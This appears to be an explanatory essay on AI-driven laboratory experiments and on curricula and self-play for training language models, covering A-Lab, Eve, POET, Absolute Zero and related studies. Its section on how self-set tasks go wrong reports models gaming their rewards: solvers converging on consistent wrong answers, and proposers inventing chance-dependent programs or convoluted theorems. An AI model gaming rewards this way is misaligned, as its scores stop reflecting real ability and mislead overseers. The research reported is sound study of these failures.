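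A-Lab also used its experimental results to improve its recipes. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes formed intermediate compounds so stable that the last step released very little energy. A-Lab found a route in which that step released almost ten times as much, and the yield rose by about 70%. It found better recipes for nine targets in this way, six of which it had previously failed to make at all. However, 30 of its 36 successes came from recipes that models had learned from the literature rather than from its own experiments.

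| What the AI does | System | Measured result | Main work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes hypotheses | OriGene | Two cancer drug targets that held up in tests | Running the experiments |
| Chooses settings | PoLARIS | Brighter crystals after 120 experiments | Choosing the materials and the goal |
| Chooses settings | A-Lab | Better recipes for nine targets | Choosing the targets and checking what A-Lab had made |
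| Runs whole studies | Eve | Nine hypotheses evaluated, three of them as predicted | Setting the scope, safety checks and some laboratory work |

### Whether experiments could be the main way to learn

The best argument for making experiments the main route is that only they can supply certain facts. Lysine's effect on yeast in concentrated sugar is one example, because the records were misleading and nobody can compute the chemistry of a whole cell. Even where people can compute an answer, they may need an experiment to find out that it's wrong. When A-Lab tried to make one oxide of lanthanum and manganese, it kept getting another, LaMnO₃, which was very unstable according to the calculations. Chemists already knew how to make LaMnO₃, so the calculations were probably wrong.

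The main argument against relying on physical experiments is that they are slow. A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that rate, it would need more than 5,000 years to run as many experiments as AlphaZero played training games in nine hours. Growing the yeast alone would take over four years if all 1,933 hypotheses were tested one after another. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

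More tests also produce more false discoveries. If all 1,933 hypotheses were false, about 97 would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. The laboratory would then have to repeat those experiments, and probably also vary the conditions slightly.

Safety concerns limit which experiments a laboratory can run. People had to approve Eve's plans, and A-Lab's builders excluded radioactive elements and toxic ones such as mercury and arsenic. These precautions are sensible, but the system can't learn much about whatever they rule out.

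A lot of laboratory technique isn't written down. A commenter at Understanding AI says that repeating an experiment often means flying someone in from the original laboratory to show how they got the machine to work. A-Lab's builders made two more of its targets just by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which are standard steps that A-Lab's program couldn't choose. The title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests that the robots also need people to fix them.

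Language models can help turn an idea for an experiment into steps for a robot. According to Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات*, this may take a scientist and an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory weeks. AutoLabs, a system built on an OpenAI model, did this for five test experiments of increasing difficulty. But it can only translate what the scientist tells it, and people often don't know which details of their own technique matter.

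### Simulators, parallel laboratories and skipped trials

Experimenting in a simulator first can reduce the cost. DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) reports on a University of Toronto system that builds a simulated copy of a laboratory before running real chemistry there. The copy could reveal that a robot arm will hit a shelf, but it won't reveal an unknown reaction unless someone has also modelled the chemistry. If that model is wrong, as it probably was for LaMnO₃, the system will learn the mistake.

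Simulators are better than physical laboratories for learning how to experiment. ARIA, a British research funding agency, asks in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) whether AI systems can infer new rules or only simple consequences of what they have already seen. A system that did well in an invented universe would have shown real skill, but it would still have to take measurements in the real universe to learn about it.

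Another reply is to run many experiments at once. Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory points out in AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* that a person can't carry out 1,000 experiments simultaneously. Robots might, but experiments in the same batch can't learn from each other. The physicist looking for a material's threshold temperature needed ten tests, one after another, to narrow the range about a thousandfold. A batch of $m$ evenly spaced tests divides the range by $m+1$, so the number of batches needed for the same result is about

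$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log(m+1)}$$

The search takes ten rounds if the laboratory runs one test at a time. With 31 tests per batch, it takes two rounds and 62 tests, and with about 1,000 per batch, it takes one round. If each test lasts six weeks, ten rounds take 60 weeks, two take 12 and one takes six. Parallel laboratories therefore shorten the search by running more tests, but it still takes at least six weeks, however many robots they use.

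The last approach is to skip experiments whose results a program can already predict. A-Lab recorded which pairs of compounds reacted and what they formed, so it didn't have to test recipes that would lead to the same intermediates. For some targets, this removed up to 80% of the possible recipes. Eve's database also made it unnecessary to test the hypothesis that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. Proline had already served as a control in the aminoadipate experiment, which showed no such effect.

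Both shortcuts reuse measurements of nearly the same thing. Skipping an experiment because of a forecast based on less similar measurements is riskier, since forecasts work best when the result resembles earlier ones. A program searching for something to protect yeast from concentrated sugar would have skipped lysine based on the records. A laboratory can guard against this by reserving some experiments for candidates that look unpromising, though it will then save less time.

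## Curricula designed by people and by machines

A laboratory robot has to choose its experiments because it would learn little from most of the possible ones. A system that practices a skill has the same problem with tasks, since it learns nothing from those it always solves or always fails. A curriculum is meant to keep supplying it with tasks that it solves only some of the time.

### Why difficulty matters in reinforcement learning

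In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from a problem only if its group of attempts contains both successes and failures. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is highest when $p$ is 1/2. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the strength of the signal also depends on the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at the same point. For GRPO, the usual training method, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that the improvement from one update is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$.

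| Success rate | Chance that eight attempts include a success and a failure | Improvement per update, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 57% | 22% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 22% |

The best training tasks change as the model improves. Suppose a problem has $n$ independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability $s$. It solves half of such problems when $n = \log(1/2)/\log s$. That is one step if $s$ is 50%, about seven if it is 90%, and about 69 if it is 99%. A model that starts at 50% would almost never earn a reward on 69-step problems, but it might learn to solve them by training on shorter ones first.

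The 50% rule is only about how fast a model learns a given task, not whether the task is worth learning. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists five measures of the learning signal that all peak at 50%, but points out that nobody wants the finished model to succeed only half the time. A model that solves a problem half the time can already solve it, and Chen and colleagues found that practising such problems can make a model lose the ability to solve others. Someone who wants a model to gain new abilities may do better to train it on problems it solves 1% of the time, even though progress is slower.

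### Why order matters less when the model sees the answers

In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the best-known case for curricula in machine learning. They reported that networks could learn faster and generalise better if they saw easy examples first. Animal trainers already worked this way. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) notes that animals often fail to learn a task without graded steps, but that curricula have brought little benefit on standard machine-learning datasets.

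Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested whether ordering examples by difficulty improves training, using more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored each picture's difficulty, started with a small part of the data and added the rest on one of 180 schedules. Some classifiers got the easiest pictures first, some the hardest, and some a random selection. None of these orders was significantly better than ordinary shuffled training.

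This is probably because training shows a classifier the right answer after every guess. If the classifier gave that answer a probability of $p$, training pushes the answer's score up in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is strongest on the examples it gets most wrong. RL gives no push on a task the system always fails. Under ordinary shuffled training, similar networks also learned the pictures in much the same order, so in a sense they already had a curriculum. Showing the hardest pictures first could change that order, but it didn't make the finished networks better.

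Easy-first training did help when Wu and colleagues cut the training time to a twentieth or less, or gave some of the pictures wrong labels. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), putting the examples in a suitable order also helped. The network learned the general rule directly, whereas it would normally have memorised the examples long before learning the rule.

### A curriculum with help from a teacher

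Yue and colleagues had found that RLVR improves a model's first attempt at a problem but not the range of problems it can solve in hundreds of attempts. In June 2026 Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit with a curriculum. They gave each of five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at every problem in a set of mathematics exercises, then sorted the problems by how many attempts the model had needed.

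The researchers picked 20 to 43 problems at the edge of the student model's ability, including some it had never solved. A teacher model wrote a solution to each, with a check halfway through and a brief look at another method, and the student trained to imitate these solutions. The researchers then trained the student with ordinary GRPO on problems of varying difficulty, including enough that it could sometimes solve. They repeated the procedure three times, measuring the student's abilities again each time.

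They compared the results with those of the starting models and of plain RLVR. On three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, they succeeded in 226 of these cases and lost only 38 problems they could solve before. The later ProRL model, by contrast, had lost more problems than it gained.

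The experiment doesn't show that the curriculum caused the gain, because it included no model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL, or on the sorted problems without the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves. If the teacher accounts for most of the gain, the method won't work for problems that no teacher can solve.

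Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. A DeepSeek model made for reasoning solved 16.7% of the problems in a 2024 competition in 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for an older Llama model not made for reasoning. The test may have held the reasoning models back, perhaps by limiting the length of answers. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to answer within that limit.

The benefit of repeating the procedure is also unclear. One Qwen model started with 113 training problems it couldn't solve, and had 41 left after the first round and 45 after the third. Another model stalled similarly, though a third model kept improving.

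### Tasks that people build

AI companies use existing exercises and also commission new tasks, often with an environment in which the model can act and a grader that scores the result. To train a model in bookkeeping, for example, a company might order a copy of an accounting program filled with invented invoices. An accountant would write tasks such as finding a double payment, and a program would check the accounts afterwards. If a task has no exact answer, the accountant can write a list of criteria for another model to apply. The company can then drop the tasks that its current model always or never solves.

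The argument for having people design curricula is that they know which skills matter and often know the steps that lead to them. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Sutton and Javed, co-host Alfred Lin said that school had given him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than experience could have. A good course leaves out most of the mistakes people made while developing the subject. An algorithm that picks tasks by difficulty alone would not favor bookkeeping over an equally difficult but pointless puzzle.

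People can't lay out the steps to something they don't know. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Before anyone could prepare the right training data, he says, experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly. Nor can anyone write, with any confidence, the intermediate exercises that would lead to a new theory of Alzheimer's disease.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, thinks people should build better environments. In a response to Silver and Sutton's essay on the era of experience, it argues that human data is changing into "rich, interactive environments" rather than coming to an end, and that Scale is uniquely placed to build them. Scale may be right that agents need good places to practise, but it would profit if AI companies believed this. Sutton and Javed have the opposite interest, since their company, Oak Lab, is trying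 to build agents that don't need such products.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton makes a general argument against relying on human design. He writes that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but that methods that use more and more computation, such as search and learning, did better in the end. AlphaGo Zero's victory over programs that had started from human games is an example of this, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it made him feel vindicated.

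He says prior human knowledge and learning should complement each other, but that researchers who are fond of such knowledge tend to neglect learning. He thinks language models illustrate both sides of the lesson, because their developers found a way to use enormous amounts of computation but came to depend on a finite supply of human text.

The same objection seems to apply less strongly to commissioned tasks. Their number grows with hours of expert work rather than with computing power, but a task gives a model much less information than a worked solution does. People chose chess for AlphaZero and wrote down its rules without limiting how well it could play, so the lesson counts more strongly against telling a system how to solve a problem than against choosing the problem for it. People can also give a system a goal they don't know how to reach and let it find the steps, as Google DeepMind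 did when AlphaProof practised on variants of problems it couldn't solve.

### Opponents and obstacle courses

The simplest way for a machine to make its own curriculum is to play against itself. AlphaZero did this, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and it won about half the games that were not drawn. Self-play therefore kept the difficulty near the most informative level without anyone having to plan it.

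This depends on having a two-player game. POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, extends the idea to tasks without an opponent. It trains simulated two-legged walkers, each on its own obstacle course. As the walkers improve, POET periodically makes altered copies of the courses, for instance with wider gaps or higher stumps. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and gives priority to those that differ most from earlier courses. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

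These transfers were important. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along with a knee near the floor, which worked well enough that small changes didn't improve it. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. This upright walker beat the original when POET brought it back to the flat course.

The researchers then trained new walkers directly on some of the hardest courses POET had produced, which failed. Gradually increasing the difficulty of the obstacles until they matched those courses failed too. This is good evidence that the useful steps towards a goal may not look like easier versions of it, which is a problem for human designers, who would naturally choose easier versions. However, the evidence comes from one simulated world in which people had decided what an obstacle could be.

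### How Absolute Zero sets its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A single model invents programming tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A code executor checks both the tasks and the solutions by running Python programs.

In one of the tasks, the program takes a list of numbers and a limit $k$, and returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch with at most $k$ different numbers in it. The input is the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 with a limit of 2. To produce a task like this, the proposer looks at six earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. The executor runs the program twice and rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives a different output the second time. Here the program returns 4 both times, for the stretch 1, 2, 1, 2, so the task is valid and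 the correct answer is 4, which the proposer didn't have to work out.

The solver then receives the program and the input and must predict the output without running the program. It works through the list one number at a time, dropping numbers from the front whenever there are more than two different values, and answers 4. The executor confirms that this matches the real output, and the solver gets a reward of 1.

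The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, which the system estimates from eight attempts. If $\bar r$ is the success rate, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the solver got this task right in two of eight attempts, the proposer would earn 0.75. It would earn 0.5 for four successes and 0.875 for one. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for the hardest tasks that the solver can still occasionally do, rather than those it solves about half the time.

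The same program can also be used for other kinds of task. In one, the solver gets the program and the output, 4, and has to find an input that produces it. A list of four 1s with a limit of 1 would be correct, even though the proposer used a different input. In another, the solver gets a description with some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

Zhao and colleagues started with pretrained models and gave them only one example, a program that returns its input. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on human-made mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had practised on human-made problems. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

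Inventing and solving small Python puzzles improved the model's mathematics impressively. But the model chose its tasks from a narrow range, because people had picked the programming language, the kinds of task and the filters, and it had already learned from a lot of human code in pretraining. Each model also got only one attempt per test problem, so the scores don't show whether it learned to solve problems it couldn't have solved before, even with more attempts.

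Learning to choose tasks also made only a small difference. When the researchers trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward for the tasks it invented, the overall score of another 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from an endless supply of valid, varied tasks with correct answers. Starting from human-written programming problems instead of the model's own gave better programming scores at first, but the advantage disappeared with more training.

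### How self-set tasks go wrong

Researchers have since built several systems on the same principle. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), R-Zero trains a challenger to write problems at the edge of a solver's ability, and Agent0 extends this to tasks that require tools. The same survey describes collapse as the default outcome for systems that lack a strict filter on their tasks or a reward tied to reality.

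In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to invent programs and predict their outputs, as in Absolute Zero. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to around 70%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% with every reward they used. The proposer had started writing programs whose output depended on chance or on details of how Python displays numbers, so the solver learned nothing useful even from a reward based on the executor's answers.

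In some runs, the solver was rewarded when its answer matched its other attempts, whether or not it was right. Without the filter, its attempts soon all gave the same wrong answer and earned full reward. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the solver's rewards began to drift away from its real accuracy. Its test score hardly changed at that level, so someone watching only the score would have had little warning that it would fall to 0.4% when the filter let through 40%.

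A valid task can still be useless. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by requiring each new program to build on earlier ones, but the model often just returned the earlier program's result unchanged. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invents theorems in Lean for a solver to prove. When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the system learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. Eventually more than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". They were difficult to prove, but practising on them didn't help with anything else.

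Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each invented theorem for how clearly it is stated and how relevant it is to an unsolved target. For a target about the sides of a triangle, the system could now invent a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural first step towards a proof by cases. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of about 3,300 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts each. The small model had an advantage because it had practised on those theorems, but the researchers also projected that it would eventually solve 7% more than with RL alone.

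The guide relied on people to supply the standards it applied. The researchers wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the invented theorems, noticed what was wrong with them and told the guide to mark such theorems down.

Repetition is another common failure. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls one form of it "Diversity Illusion", in which a system's problems only seem varied. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that language is more prone to this than games because games have fixed rules that define legal moves and clear objectives. Without a checker, the proposer can't measure difficulty properly. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the proposer's tasks may then swing between trivial and impossible, and that it will favour neat, familiar tasks over things like subtle metaphors.

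Progress tends to stop even when nothing goes wrong. With a perfect filter, Pu and colleagues' model learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then hardly at all. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were suitable for training, mainly because the proposer could no longer find ones of the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that such systems plateau when they produce more data without producing more that the model can learn. They also recommend outside sources, along with a larger model to absorb what the new tasks contain.

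*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that a closed loop can't add information on its own. This is true of a model that learns only from its own output. But a Python executor or Lean does computation that the model hasn't done, so its results can be new to the model even though they follow from rules the model already has. The plateaus may therefore show only that small models are bad at inventing tasks for themselves, and they don't prove that such tasks must run out in mathematics or programming.

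### Letting agents set their own subproblems

Sutton wants agents to set tasks for themselves while they interact with the world. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports on Sutton's July talk about a design called OaK (Options and Knowledge). An option is a skill, such as opening a door, that the agent can carry out over many small actions. For each relevant feature of its situation, the agent would set itself the subproblem of bringing that feature about and learn an option that does so. It would then learn what each option leads to and plan with options instead of single actions.

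A robot that noticed the difference between an open and a closed door would practise opening doors. It would get feedback on each attempt, even if at first it rarely achieved its real goal, such as delivering a parcel. Practising such subproblems addresses the lack of reward that also stops RLVR from learning problems too hard for the model to solve. Sutton wants the agent alone to choose its subproblems, because the right ones depend on a world that its designers only partly know.

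He says that nobody can build OaK yet and that human-level AI may take another five, ten or even twenty years. OaK is therefore a research plan rather than evidence that agents can choose good subproblems.

His objection to synthetic data also comes from his view that the world is too complex for any simulator. He told Sequoia Capital that a program can't generate what is going on in another person's mind, or exactly how a particular robot's motors will wear. This is a good objection to a simulated patient or factory. It doesn't apply to Absolute Zero's synthetic tasks, because they don't model the physical world and the executor's output is by definition the right answer.

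### What makes a self-set task worth learning

Most of these systems rely on difficulty, which is the easiest quality to measure, but a task can be suitably difficult without being worth learning. This was true of the theorems full of alternatives, and it is true of memorising a telephone directory. Curiosity rewards based on learning progress have the same weakness.

Bailey and colleagues judge a task by whether it helps with a target that someone already cares about. They found that as their solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems invented for that target were suitable for practice. This is consistent with the invented theorems leading up to the target, though a solver improving for other reasons would probably have shown the same pattern. The method also needs people to supply the targets, which here came mostly from existing mathematics exercises.

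A more direct test is to train one copy of the system with a task and another without it, then compare how well they do on other tasks. This would be expensive for a large model, and a single task would rarely make a measurable difference. The result also depends on which other tasks are included. If they include scientific questions, someone has to check the answers, which may take a laboratory.

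An agent like Sutton's could keep the skills it later uses in plans that earn reward and forget the rest. That would remove many useless skills, but it might also discard some whose value only becomes clear later. Standing up was such a skill for POET's walker, which could shuffle across flat ground without it.
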